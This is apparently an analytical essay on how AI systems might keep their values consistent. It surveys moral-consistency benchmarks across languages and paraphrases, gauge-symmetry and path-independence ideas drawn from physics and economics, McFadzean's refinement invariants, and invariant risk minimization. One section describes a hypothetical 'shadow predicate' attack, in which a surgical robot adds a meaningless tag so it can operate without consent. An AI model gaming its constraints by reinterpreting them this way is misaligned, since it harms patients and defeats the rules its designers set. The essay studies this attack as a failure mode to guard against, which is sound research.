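*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far 13 existing models meet these conditions by giving them moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. On questions translated from English, the models' English verdicts differed from their Spanish verdicts 18% of the time, from their Russian verdicts 20% of the time and from their Chinese verdicts 21% of the time. One question was about someone who stopped exercising with their trainer because the trainer was taking a break after overworking. One model accepted this excuse in four languages but rejected it in Arabic.

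To check that mistranslation wasn't the main cause, Farid and colleagues compared numerical representations of the sentences. Each scenario's representation was close to those of its translations and far from those of other scenarios. That rules out gross errors, but a small change that matters morally could still pass the check. The researchers also used a benchmark with answers from native speakers of each language. The models agreed with these speakers most in English, with a score of 0.75 out of 1, and least in Hindi, with 0.32. Averaging a model's verdicts over all six languages would make it consistent across them, but might make its English answers worse.

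Differences between languages can also reflect poor comprehension. On one set of questions in *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), five models scored between 86% and 96% in English and between 54% and 87% in Vietnamese. A model that answers differently in two languages may have the same values in both but misunderstand the question in one.

Paraphrases within one language avoid this problem. Libert and colleagues tested nine leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as agents facing three dilemmas. In one, a chemical leak was developing, but the agent had been ordered to wait for legal review. In another, the agent could sell an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer asked directly about data policies, but the agent had been told to provide only a link. Each dilemma had five levels of stakes and five paraphrases, and they ran each combination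 100 times.

With the stakes held fixed, changing the paraphrase changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. These are worst cases, and the models did much better on monotonicity, where only five of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma scored below 0.9 out of 1.

Other studies found that paraphrasing had much less effect. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models on 10 pairs of paraphrases, and each model gave both versions the same verdict in nine or ten pairs. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested two models in games where the moral choice could lose them points, and rewording the instructions changed their moral behaviour by about two percentage points on average. Both tests were small. Madur's consistency measure also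 used only the yes-or-no verdict, so a model that became much less sure of its answer could still count as consistent. Libert and colleagues instead measured rates, and they chose dilemmas with two defensible answers.

Madur's study includes a direct test of the principle behind the embezzler example. The test used 10 scenarios, each in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's nationality, religion or age. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict in three of the 10 scenarios and GPT-5.5 in two. With extended reasoning, each model changed its verdict in one scenario.

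*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses a much larger test set of 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits to the text changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is hardly more than random variation, since 4% to 13% of verdicts changed when the models were given the same text again. Changing the point of view, for example by retelling a first-person story neutrally, changed 24.3%. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because readers can learn something about a person from how they tell their own story.

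### Consistent but wrong

An AI that answers "no" to every moral question passes every test of invariance. Real models can be too rigid as well. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios with small edits, such as replacing "shame" with "shave" in a scenario about cutting off an elder's beard to shame him. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, and −0.32 to someone who always pays off debts before buying food for their children. An OpenAI model rated the two 3.7 and 3.81.

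Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similarly rigid in the data-policy dilemma. It gave the customer the information almost every time, at every level of stakes, and earned one of the highest scores for that dilemma. But it still did so after the legal team warned that the documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online instead.

Training can make a model more consistent, for instance by penalizing inconsistent answers, but improvement on one symmetry need not extend to others. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options fell from 14.3% to 6.6% after a model was trained on its own assessments of its moral arguments. The model's tendency to side with whoever was telling the story barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%.

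In that second test, the model received each side's account of the same quarrel and told both narrators they were right. Its answer was invariant when it should have been equivariant. If the first narrator is right, the second is wrong, so the verdict on the narrator should reverse when the other person tells the story. Group averaging can enforce this by reversing the sign of the second answer before taking the mean. If the model's support for the narrator, on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.9 in one telling and 0.7 in the other, the averaged model supports the first narrator by (0.9 − 0.7)/2, or 0.1. It no longer sides with both people, but its verdict is nearly neutral.

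## Constraints modelled on gauge symmetry in physics

Group averaging makes an AI's answers agree across different versions of a question, but it doesn't address an agent that changes its world model several times. The agent has to carry its goal from each model to the next, and the final goal may depend on the sequence of models. Physicists have mathematics for this kind of problem. Pia Malaney and Eric Weinstein applied it to the cost of living, and David McFadzean has used parts of it in a proposal about AI values.

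### Gauge symmetry and parallel transport

Electric current depends only on differences in voltage. If an engineer adds 1,000 volts to every voltage on a circuit diagram, the circuit behaves as before. This is a *gauge transformation*, a change of description that people take to make no difference to what is described. A theory has *gauge symmetry* if its predictions stay the same under such changes. *General covariance* similarly requires the laws of physics to have the same form in every smooth coordinate system, since coordinates are only labels for places and times.

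Comparisons become harder when everyone can choose their own units. Smolin (2009), in *Time and symmetry in models of economic markets*, illustrates this with traders who each value goods and currencies as they like. The number in a single exchange then means little, but a round trip that starts and ends in the same currency has a meaningful result. Suppose £100 buys $130, which buys 19,500 yen, which buys £105. If Japan replaced every 100 yen with one new yen, the yen figure would drop to 195, but the trader would still end up with £105.

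Physicists call the rule for converting one place's units to the next place's a *connection*. Carrying something along a path by that rule is *parallel transport*. If something carried around a small loop comes back changed, the connection has *curvature*. In the currency example, the curvature is the 5% profit.

The same thing happens to an arrow carried around a globe. The arrow starts at the North Pole, pointing down the Greenwich meridian. It travels down that meridian to the equator, a quarter of the way round the equator to the east, and back up to the pole, without ever turning. It points south the whole way, so it ends up pointing down the meridian at 90° east, at a right angle to its original direction.

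Gauge symmetry allows something carried around a loop to come back changed. Gravity and electromagnetism are both forms of curvature, which produces such changes. The symmetry requires only that the result of a loop not depend on anyone's choice of units. *Path independence*, the requirement that every loop bring things back unchanged, is an additional condition.

### A loop of three models

For value updates, the places are world models, the utility function is what gets carried between them, and the connection is the rule for choosing translation maps. Suppose an agent with utility function U0 moves from model M0 to M1, then to M2, then back to M0. At each step, a map (φ1, then φ2, then φ3) takes states of the new model to states of the old one. The agent ends with the utility function U0∘φ1∘φ2∘φ3. Path independence requires this to equal aU0 + b for some a > 0, so that the agent ranks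 gambles as it did at the start.

The main argument for the condition is that the order in which an agent makes discoveries shouldn't affect its values. If it did, two agents could begin with the same goal, learn the same things and want different outcomes. Someone who controlled what an agent learned, and when, could also steer its values without giving it false evidence.

A robot that sorts apples shows how the condition can fail. Its first model divides apples into two kinds, red sweet ones and green sour ones, and its goal is to collect the red sweet ones. Its later models group apples differently, and the robot matches the kinds in each new model to those in the previous one by the only feature the two models share.

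| Model | Kinds of apple | Matched by | Kind the robot now wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | red and sweet; green and sour | | red and sweet |
| M1 | sweet and soft; sour and firm | taste | sweet and soft |
| M2 | soft and green; firm and red | texture | soft and green |
| M0 again | red and sweet; green and sour | colour | green and sour |

Every step looks reasonable, yet the robot ends up wanting the apples it used to avoid. This can happen even if the models are all equally accurate. Suppose the orchard has equal numbers of six varieties: red-sweet-soft, red-sweet-firm, red-sour-firm, green-sour-firm, green-sour-soft and green-sweet-soft. Each model then describes four of the six correctly.

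Making the robot less certain of each match doesn't help. If it gives each match a probability of 2/3, the values 1 and 0 become 2/3 and 1/3 in M1, and 5/9 and 4/9 in M2. Back in M0, green apples get 14/27 and red ones 13/27. The gap is small, but its size has no meaning when there are only two outcomes, and the robot still prefers green.

Path independence would rule out this chain of updates, but it wouldn't determine how to repair the chain. There are two ways to match the kinds at each step, so there are eight ways to link the three models, and four of them satisfy path independence. Three of those four override one of the natural matches, and the other overrides all three. Someone still has to decide whether colour, taste or texture matters least.

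The condition can also be too easy or too hard to meet. An agent could close the loop by saving U0 and reloading it whenever it returned to M0, however badly it had behaved in between. But if translation maps alone had to restore every possible goal after every loop, including a trip to another model and back, each map would have to match states one to one, so only relabellings would qualify. De Blanc's maps for the corridor would fail because they are only roughly inverse to each other. Any loop through a coarser model would also fail, because that model can't represent every distinction made in the original.

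### Prices when tastes change

A cost-of-living index compares a shopper's position at two times, although prices, products and tastes may all have changed. Malaney's 1996 thesis at Harvard, partly based on joint work with Weinstein, treats the index as parallel transport. As Smolin presents it, the principle is that swapping goods for others of equal price leaves the cost of living unchanged, so only changes in price count. If a shopper buys quantities qₐ at prices pₐ, the index is

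P = exp ∫ (Σ qₐ dpₐ) / (Σ qₐ pₐ),

where the integral follows the whole history of prices and purchases. Each small percentage change in a price counts in proportion to the share of spending on that good. Economists call this the Divisia index.

The index is path-dependent. Suppose a shopper spends 80% of her money on coconuts while their price doubles. Her taste for them then fades, and she is spending only 20% on them when the price halves. Her old taste then returns. Prices and purchases are back where they started, but the index has risen by a factor of 2^0.8 × 2^−0.2, or about 1.52.

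Price statisticians usually treat such results as errors. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, want an index to pass the *time reversal test*, which means that measuring from one period to another and back should give no overall change. The Carli index, a plain average of price ratios, fails this test. If tea doubles in price while coffee halves, the index rises 25%, and when both prices return to their old levels, it rises another 25%. A related problem, *chain drift*, appears when prices and purchases fluctuate because of sales or seasons. Diewert and Shimizu address it by comparing many periods together instead of two at a time. An agent could likewise match all its models together, and the sorting robot would then see that its three matches conflict.

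Malaney defends path dependence. In an example summarised in The Portal Wiki's *The Index Number Problem*, two consumers start and end with the same basket but experience different inflation because they follow different paths, as when one joins a fad. Malaney thinks it fairer for the index to reflect this. She assumes "psychological neutrality", meaning that a change of taste doesn't in itself make anyone better or worse off. Even so, the coconut buyer can now get her original basket at its original price, so a pension raised by 52% would leave her much better off than at the start.

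Path dependence in values is easier to defend if the agent learned something about its goal along the way, which the sorting robot did not. For example, a robot should return with a different utility function if its owner told it halfway round the loop that she likes green apples.

Malaney and Weinstein presented a more general theory at the University of Chicago in 2021. It uses only a shopper's ranking of baskets, so any increasing relabelling of her utilities counts as a gauge transformation. Nguyen (2021), in *A Response to Economics as Gauge Theory*, argues that the theory contributes nothing to calculating inflation. He is an expert in gauge theory but notes that he has no training in economics.

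In his example, two goods have fixed prices, which we can set at $1 each. A shopper's utility is q₁ᵗq₂, and t rises from 1 to 2 as she comes to care more about the first good. With $6 she at first buys three of each, and later four of the first and two of the second. The index is the amount of money that would now make her as well off as $6 used to, divided by $6, so it is 1 if she needs $6 and 2 if she needs $12. Her old and new rankings each compare baskets under the tastes she had at the time, but neither compares a basket then with a basket now.

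Every connection supplies the missing comparison. Nguyen concludes that one of Malaney and Weinstein's results is a tautology, because it holds for any way of adjusting prices. Malaney and Weinstein also conjectured that only their own rule makes no adjustment over no time, reverses when time runs backwards, and combines correctly over successive periods. Nguyen answers that this appears to be false unless they clarify it, since the same properties hold for a rule that equates the same sum of money with the same welfare at all times, which implies no inflation even if every price doubles.

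General relativity avoids this problem because it requires that transport preserve lengths and that the connection have no twist (or "torsion"), and only one connection meets both conditions. Smolin hoped that gauge symmetry would narrow the choice of economic theories in a similar way. Nguyen doesn't see what would make Malaney and Weinstein's connection special. Anyone who proposes a connection for value updates also has to justify choosing it, because consistency conditions don't establish that a state in M1 is as good as a state in M0.

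### McFadzean's two invariants

Gauge language is rare in work on AI and usually concerns beliefs or representations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) uses "gauge ambiguity" to analyse the tangled representations that ordinary training produces. *Theoretical Foundations for Semantic Cognition in Artificial Intelligence* (Dumbrava, 2025) has a chapter on "semantic gauge equivalence".

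The most explicit proposal for values is Axionic Agency, a self-published series by McFadzean that lists ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author. The papers on changes of ontology are all dated 17 December 2025. In this framework, an agent's values are a set of constraints, and each possible situation either satisfies or violates them. McFadzean (2025), in *II.1 — Ontological Refinement and Semantic Transport*, allows a change of ontology only if it is an *admissible refinement*, which must meet four conditions:

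- It increases what the agent can express or predict, and keeps the old distinctions expressible.
- The agent can restate its old claims or explain why it made them and why they fail.
- No term has a meaning that is simply asserted, such as a label fixed to one particular thing.
- No new values enter except through the interpretation of existing ones.

*Semantic transport* then carries the meanings of the agent's terms into the new ontology. It must preserve the relations between them and not redefine a term so that a constraint becomes empty. *II.2 — Interpretation Preservation* (McFadzean, 2025) adds that constraints must not become always satisfied or always violated, and must still apply to hypothetical cases instead of justifying whatever the agent has already done.

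McFadzean looks for properties that survive every such change. In *II.3 — Candidate Semantic Invariants* (2025), he considers six candidates, rules out any that mention particular entities such as "humans" or "me", and finds that two survive.

The *Refinement Symmetry Invariant*, or RSI, concerns the roles that appear in the constraints. *II.3.2 — Formalizing RSI via Semantic Gauge Structure* (McFadzean, 2025) defines a gauge transformation as a rearrangement of roles that preserves the links between constraints and never changes which constraints a situation violates. Suppose a hospital robot must feed patients before visitors. Swapping "patient" and "visitor" changes which situations break the rule, so the swap isn't a gauge transformation. If a refinement made it one, the robot would have lost the distinction between patients and visitors, and RSI would reject the refinement. RSI does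 allow new symmetries that only shuffle duplicate labels.

The *Anti-Trivialization Invariant*, or ATI, concerns the set of situations that satisfy all the constraints. McFadzean writes this set as S₀ before the refinement and S₁ after it, and R is the map from old situations to new ones. In *II.3.3 — Anti-Trivialization Invariant (ATI)* (2025), he requires that

S₁ ⊆ R(S₀),

so every satisfying situation in the new ontology must come from a satisfying one in the old. The aim is to stop an agent from meeting its constraints by reinterpreting them instead of changing the world.

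McFadzean tests both invariants against five attacks in *II.3.4 — Adversarial Refinement Attacks* (2025). The most important uses a *shadow predicate*. Suppose a surgical robot has the rule "if the patient is a person, they must have consented". The robot adds a hidden tag to its ontology that predicts nothing and that it can switch on and off. The rule becomes "if the patient is a tagged person, they must have consented", so the robot can remove someone's tag and operate without consent. He finds that RSI misses this attack because the links between constraints look unchanged, while ATI blocks it because operating on an unwilling patient has become satisfactory without any satisfying ancestor.

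### Checking the mathematics

McFadzean also gives ATI in a backward form, R⁻¹(S₁) ⊆ S₀, which he calls equivalent. It requires that if the new counterpart of an old situation satisfies the constraints, the old situation did too. The two forms agree if R matches old and new situations one to one, but not in general. The forward form excludes every satisfying situation that has no counterpart in the old model, while the backward form does not restrict them.

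In the surgical robot example, the old ontology records only whether the patient consented, and the new one splits each of those two situations into a tagged and an untagged version. McFadzean writes R as an ordinary function, so each old situation has a single counterpart, say the tagged version. The backward form then doesn't block the attack, because "untagged and unwilling" isn't the counterpart of anything. The forward form blocks it but also makes "untagged and willing" a violation, so the robot would have to refuse a consenting patient for lacking a meaningless tag.

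The natural fix is to let R send each old situation to all its new versions. The forward form then works as McFadzean intends, accepting willing patients with or without a tag and no one else. The backward form also requires us to decide when an old situation belongs to R⁻¹(S₁).

| How R works | Forward form | Backward form |
|---|---|---|
| One counterpart for each old situation | Blocks the attack, but rejects untagged willing patients | Lets the attack through |
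| All versions; an old situation counts if any version satisfies | Blocks the attack | Blocks the attack |
| All versions; an old situation counts only if every version satisfies | Blocks the attack | Lets the attack through |

McFadzean says that an agent's success set "can only shrink or stay the same". If each situation has one counterpart, the number of satisfying situations can't grow. If R includes all versions, the number can grow, because one satisfying situation (the patient consented) has become two. But the part of the old ontology that those situations come from still can't grow.

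Whether the set can shrink depends on the rigidity clause that McFadzean adds to RSI in *II.3.1 — Refinement Symmetry Invariant (RSI)* (2025). Under this clause, an old situation satisfies the constraints if and only if its image does. A satisfying situation therefore can't stop satisfying them, although he describes ATI as allowing satisfaction to be "lost" in a refinement. If each situation has a single counterpart, the forward form and the rigidity clause together give S₁ = R(S₀), so the set can't shrink.

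If R includes all versions and the rigidity clause applies to each of them, RSI alone blocks the shadow predicate, contrary to McFadzean's verdict. We can then write the result with a translation map φ that sends each new situation to the old one it is a version of, its ancestor. If U is 1 for satisfying situations and 0 for the rest, the two invariants give U1(s) = U0(φ(s)) when s has an ancestor and U1(s) = 0 when it doesn't. The first case is the simple formula that gave both isotopes of carbon full value.

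That formula can't account for a discovery that something forbidden is harmless. Suppose a kitchen robot must never serve mouldy food, and then learns that the mould in blue cheese is harmless. Because "mouldy" was a violation, every version of it remains one, including blue cheese. McFadzean says that his conditions allow genuine insight that improves prediction, but the formula for ATI contains no such exception.

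Without the rigidity clause, satisfying situations can drop out, and under ATI they can never be restored. An agent that wrongly lost 5% of the remaining ones at each of 20 refinements would keep about 36%. McFadzean also excludes any mechanism for rolling back a change or asking a user.

The rule for novelty is just as strict. If a medical AI discovers a treatment whose outcome is unlike any in its old model, it must count that outcome as a failure. McFadzean accepts this as a safeguard against agents that gain satisfaction merely by inventing new categories. But if a new model replaces the old one completely, no situation in it has an ancestor, so nothing satisfies the constraints. The update then breaks the ban on constraints that are always violated, and the agent has no admissible way to adopt the new model, even if it is better.

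Unlike Malaney and Weinstein, McFadzean doesn't consider loops. If every refinement adds to what an agent can express, no series of refinements leads back to the first model. Two different series could still lead to the same richer model, and neither invariant requires both series to produce the same values.

### The claimed no-go results

*II.4 — Failure Theorems* (McFadzean, 2025) presents five results about what can't work. It gives a few lines of argument for each, but none of these arguments proves what McFadzean claims.

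"Goal Fixation No-Go" is the claim that a fixed goal is incompatible with admissible refinement. McFadzean argues that refinement changes the structures that give a goal its meaning, so the goal can't stay the same unless something external fixes its terms. That is plausible for the move from Newton's idea of the present to Einstein's. But if a heating controller learns what colour the walls are, each of its old states splits into several new ones, one for each colour. The controller can keep its goal unchanged by giving each new state s the utility U0(φ(s)), where φ maps s to the old state it came from and U0 is the original utility function.

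The next two results are that neither RSI nor ATI is enough without the other. To show that RSI isn't enough, McFadzean uses the shadow predicate as an example of a change that preserves interpretation and passes RSI. But the shadow predicate makes constraints easier to satisfy "by reinterpretation alone", which his own definition of preservation rules out. His example for ATI is a refinement that makes two roles interchangeable without changing which situations satisfy the agent's constraints. RSI rejects this refinement and ATI doesn't, so the invariants do differ. However, the refinement doesn't permit anything that the constraints ruled out before.

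McFadzean then claims that any weaker scheme gives the agent an "escape route". If an escape route is a violation of RSI or ATI, the claim is true by definition, since a scheme that doesn't imply both invariants permits a violation of one of them. If the term means harmful behaviour, he would need to show that every violation leads to harm, and the interchangeable roles are a counterexample.

McFadzean's final result is that any appeal to a term's "true meaning" either relies on an outside authority or reduces to the two invariants, but he doesn't show that every account of meaning from inside the agent reduces to them. He also leaves open whether any well-behaved system can satisfy RSI indefinitely.

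McFadzean acknowledges that the five results wouldn't make an agent safe even if they all held. In *II.6 — Structural Alignment* (2025), he writes that his framework "specifies how values survive, not which values should survive". The framework doesn't guarantee benevolence or human survival, and an agent with cruel constraints could satisfy both invariants by staying cruel.

### Kretschmann's objection

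In 1917, soon after Einstein published general relativity, the physicist Erich Kretschmann argued that general covariance places no limit on the physical content of a theory, because anyone with enough ingenuity could rewrite any theory in covariant form. Einstein accepted the point but still thought covariance was a useful guide, because some theories look simple in that form and others look contrived.

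Dropped objects accelerate downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. In coordinates where z is height, this rule involves only z, but in tilted coordinates it involves all three coordinates, so its form depends on the choice of axes. If d is an arrow of length one that points down, the rule can be written as "acceleration equals 9.8d", which has the same form however the axes are tilted. Down is still a special direction, but the symbol d now represents it.

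The usual reply distinguishes fixed background structure from what varies. In the rule for dropped objects, d is background because it affects how things move but nothing in the theory can affect it. In a fuller theory of gravity, by contrast, "down" depends on where the Earth is. Similarly, special relativity has a fixed geometry of space and time, whereas in general relativity matter bends the geometry. We find the symmetries that limit a theory's content by holding the background fixed, transforming everything else and checking whether the laws stay the same. Philosophers of physics still disagree about how to define background structure precisely.

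The same rewriting works for any goal, so a rule that value updates must have the same form in every description excludes no goal. Suppose the owner of two heaters wants A on and doesn't care about B. Her utility function changes if we swap the heaters, so it isn't invariant. But we can add a pointer p to the favoured heater and write her goal as "the heater that p marks should be on". If the swap moves p as well, the new function is invariant. For any utility function U and any group of transformations, the function V(s, g) = U(g⁻¹s) stays the same when we apply one transformation h to both the state s and the pointer g, because V(hs, hg) = U(g⁻¹h⁻¹hs) = U(g⁻¹s).

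The rule excludes nothing unless it specifies which pointers an agent may keep as fixed background. McFadzean's ban on terms with asserted meanings does specify this. It would rule out a goal that favours A for no stated reason, but it would also stop a programmer from telling an agent which of two identical rooms is hers, which is the only fact that could have settled the translation. In physics, experiments can help to show whether a structure is fixed, for example by measuring whether matter bends space. Measuring the heaters, however, would not show whether the owner's preference for A belongs in the goal, so the designer has to ask her.

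Path independence can be evaded in a similar way. If an agent's memories count as part of its world model, an agent that remembers using M1 and M2 never returns to M0. No loop closes, so the condition is satisfied however the agent's values change. For the condition to constrain those values, designers must decide which parts of the model have to match M0 for the agent to count as having returned.

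## Invariant risk minimization applied to values

A designer who uses an equivariant network or a gauge-style constraint must specify in advance which changes make no difference. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) is instead meant to learn from data what stays the same. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues designed it for prediction in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), to stop a network from relying on patterns that hold only where its training data came from.

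The main example in "Invariant Risk Minimization" is a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pastures and most of the camel photographs show deserts, so the network learns that green means cow and then fails on a cow standing on a beach. Shuffling all the photographs together hides the problem. If the designer keeps each country's photographs separate, the background proves unreliable, because cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's, while the cows themselves look the same in both. Each data source is called an *environment*. Environments differ in some ways but share the relation that the network should learn.

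### A cause, a judgment and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example with three variables. X1 has mean zero and variance σ². Y equals X1 plus noise that also has variance σ², and X2 equals Y plus noise with variance 1. So X1 causes Y, which causes X2.

Suppose that a robot tidies a room. X1 is how tidy the room is, Y is how pleased the owner is, and X2 is the score she types into an app. The robot has data from two households, with σ² = 10 in the first and σ² = 20 in the second. The best linear rules for predicting Y have these coefficients:

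| Inputs to the rule | First household | Second household |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the rule that uses X1 alone is the same in both households. The app score, X2, measures the owner's feelings with little noise, so a good rule gives it more weight when those feelings vary more. When the rule uses both inputs, the weight on X2 is σ²/(σ² + 1).

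Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization*, pools the data and minimises the average error. Here it gives X1 a weight of about 0.06 and X2 a weight of about 0.94. The resulting rule has a mean squared error below 1 in both households, while the rule that uses only X1 has errors of 10 and 20. As long as the robot stays in these households, using the score is the right choice.

The pooled rule fails when something else sets X2. Arjovsky and colleagues consider an environment in which X2 is always a million. If the robot learned to type a million into the app, the pooled rule would estimate the owner's pleasure at about 937,500. The rule that uses only X1 would be as accurate as before.

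### The constraint and the penalty

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A *representation*, written with a capital Φ, picks out features of the input, and a *classifier*, w, turns those features into a prediction. (The small φ still stands for a translation map.) If Rₑ is the average error in environment e, the method solves

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment.

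With squared error, the condition means that inputs with the same features have the same average Y in every environment that contains them. In the example, a representation that keeps X1 and drops X2 meets this condition. So does one that drops everything, because Y averages zero in both households. The method therefore has to minimise the error as well as meet the condition.

This problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty and call the result IRMv1. In this version Φ produces the prediction itself, w is fixed at 1, and training minimises

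Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

The slope shows whether multiplying every prediction by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error. For the pooled rule, the slope is 0.59 in the first household and −0.59 in the second, so its predictions are a little too large in the first and a little too small in the second. For X1 alone, the slope is zero in both. The pooled rule has much smaller errors, so X1 alone scores better only when λ, the weight on the penalty, is above about 41.

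Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRMv1 on images of handwritten digits. The network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random and coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. With ordinary training, the network was 87.4% accurate in the training environments and 17.1% accurate in the test. With IRMv1, it was 70.8% and 66.9% accurate. A perfect rule based on shape would get 75%.

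### World models as environments

For a value update, Y would be a person's judgment of how good a situation is. Such judgments can serve as data. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), for example, collected people's moral judgments of actions as single scores and used them as an agent's reward. The environments would be the successive world models, M0, M1 and so on. IRM would then require features for which the same function from features to value fits people's judgments best under every model.

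The main obstacle is that Arjovsky and colleagues assume that every environment has the same variables, measured under different conditions, but a new world model changes the variables. For example, if Φ takes a list of atoms as input, it can't be applied to a quantum field.

If each model had its own representation, Φ0 for M0 and Φ1 for M1, the constraint would be trivial to satisfy. Each representation could output the best estimate of the person's judgment that its model allows, and w could leave that number unchanged. Then w would be the best classifier under both models, whatever the estimates are based on. A robot could judge rooms by tidiness under M0 and by the score in the app under M1 and still satisfy the constraint.

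So the agent needs a translation map φ before a single Φ can serve both models. IRM could then help to check φ. Suppose a heating controller switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a faulty φ leaves the numbers unchanged. People's approval peaks at 20 in the old data and at 68 in the new data. No single function of the reading fits both, so the faulty φ violates the constraint and can be detected. But this check requires people's judgments of situations described in M1, and an agent that has just changed models may not have them. The designer must also get φ from another source, such as de Blanc's matching of structure, because a φ chosen to fit the judgments would pass the check too easily.

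Even if φ is correct, a new model changes only how the agent describes events. If the agent redescribes its old records in M1 and translates them back, it gets its old data again, and comparing two identical datasets can't show which patterns are unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about splitting one dataset at random. The variation that IRM needs would have to come from new situations, so periods or places would make better environments than the models themselves.

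An agent could avoid translation by using its percepts as the input, but de Blanc's objection to goals about percepts would then apply.

Nobody appears to have published a version of IRM in which the environments are successive world models. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) is similar in that its environments arrive one after another, but they are sets of coloured digits with the same inputs throughout. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses different phrasings of the same request as environments, and some of the requests are moral questions.

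IRM may also help less when the target is a judgment. In the dialogue that ends Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, one student argues that labels supplied by people are effects of what those people see. If so, the relation between input and label is often already stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of finding it. The students expect invariance to help more when the inputs include effects of the target, like the score in the app, or when the training data cover too few situations. An agent with a new world model may well face both problems.

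### How many environments it takes

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out when IRM succeeds in a simple setting. The label is yes or no, every feature is normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label, and the learner has unlimited data from each environment. Some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while d others, called environmental features, relate to it differently across environments. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, its best solution relies on environmental features.

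A rule based on two environmental features can look invariant across two households even when neither feature is stable. Suppose that pleased owners in one household raise their score by 3 and their tip by 1, while those in another raise the score by 1 and the tip by 3. Displeased owners lower them by the same amounts, and the noise is equal everywhere. The sum of score and tip moves by 4 in both households, so a rule based on the sum looks invariant. A third household where both signals move by only 1 would show that it isn't, because the sum would move by only 2.

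An agent might change its world model only a few times, while a large model has thousands of features that could correlate with people's judgments. Arjovsky and colleagues give a guarantee of their own for more general data, but the number of environments it requires grows with the number of inputs. They call it pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), an early attempt to extend the method, points out that the guarantee also covers only linear representations and classifiers.

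For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that passes the IRMv1 test even though it isn't invariant. They draw a ball around the environmental features of each training environment. The predictor uses only invariant features inside the balls, but outside them it uses all features, as ordinary training would. Nearly all the training data lie inside the balls, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. A sufficiently different environment lies almost entirely outside the balls. If its environmental features are associated strongly enough with the opposite labels from those in training, the predictor is wrong nearly every time.

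This result shows that the penalty can't rule out such a predictor, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. Still, an agent adopts a symmetry condition to handle situations unlike its past, and the guarantee is missing in those situations.

### When the penalty misses the invariance

IRMv1 can also fail when the environments contain all the necessary information. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the coloured digits to two clues about a label that is +1 or −1. The first clue is right 90% of the time in every environment. The second is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Given any two such environments, the original form of IRM, with unrestricted classifiers, finds the rule that uses only the first clue. As λ grows, IRMv1 instead approaches a rule that relies on the second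 clue even more than ordinary training does.

| How often the second clue is wrong | Loss of ordinary training | Loss of the true invariant rule | Loss of IRMv1 with very large λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 90% (new) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The penalty fails here because it tests only whether scaling all the predictions together would help. In the first environment, the faulty rule predicts 0.96 instead of the correct average of 0.95 when both clues point to +1, and 0.29 instead of 0.38 when only the first clue points to +1. One prediction is too high and the other too low, and the two errors cancel in the slope, as they do in the second environment. Adding more environments of the same kind, in which the second clue is wrong less than 28% of the time, leaves the faulty rule in place. Kamath and colleagues found a milder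 failure with real networks and coloured digits, in which IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training.

Small samples cause a different problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the method works and changed the error rates by up to half a percentage point, as sampling error might. Only the rule that always predicts zero still satisfied the exact constraint. An agent with that rule as its utility function would value every outcome equally. A moderate λ avoids this by tolerating small violations, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

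They also ask when an invariance found in a few environments holds in the rest of a family. With finitely many inputs and labels and unrestricted classifiers, an invariance found in almost any two environments holds in the rest if the probabilities vary *analytically*, which means so smoothly that their behaviour over any short stretch determines the rest. Continuous variation isn't enough, even with infinitely many training environments. We have no reason to think that the situations before and after a scientific revolution belong to one analytic family.

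### Ordinary training as a rival

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who also co-wrote the original IRM paper, trained 45,900 networks for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* to compare IRM with ordinary training and seven other methods on seven image datasets. When they tuned each method on held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in new environments and IRM averaged 66.0%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point.

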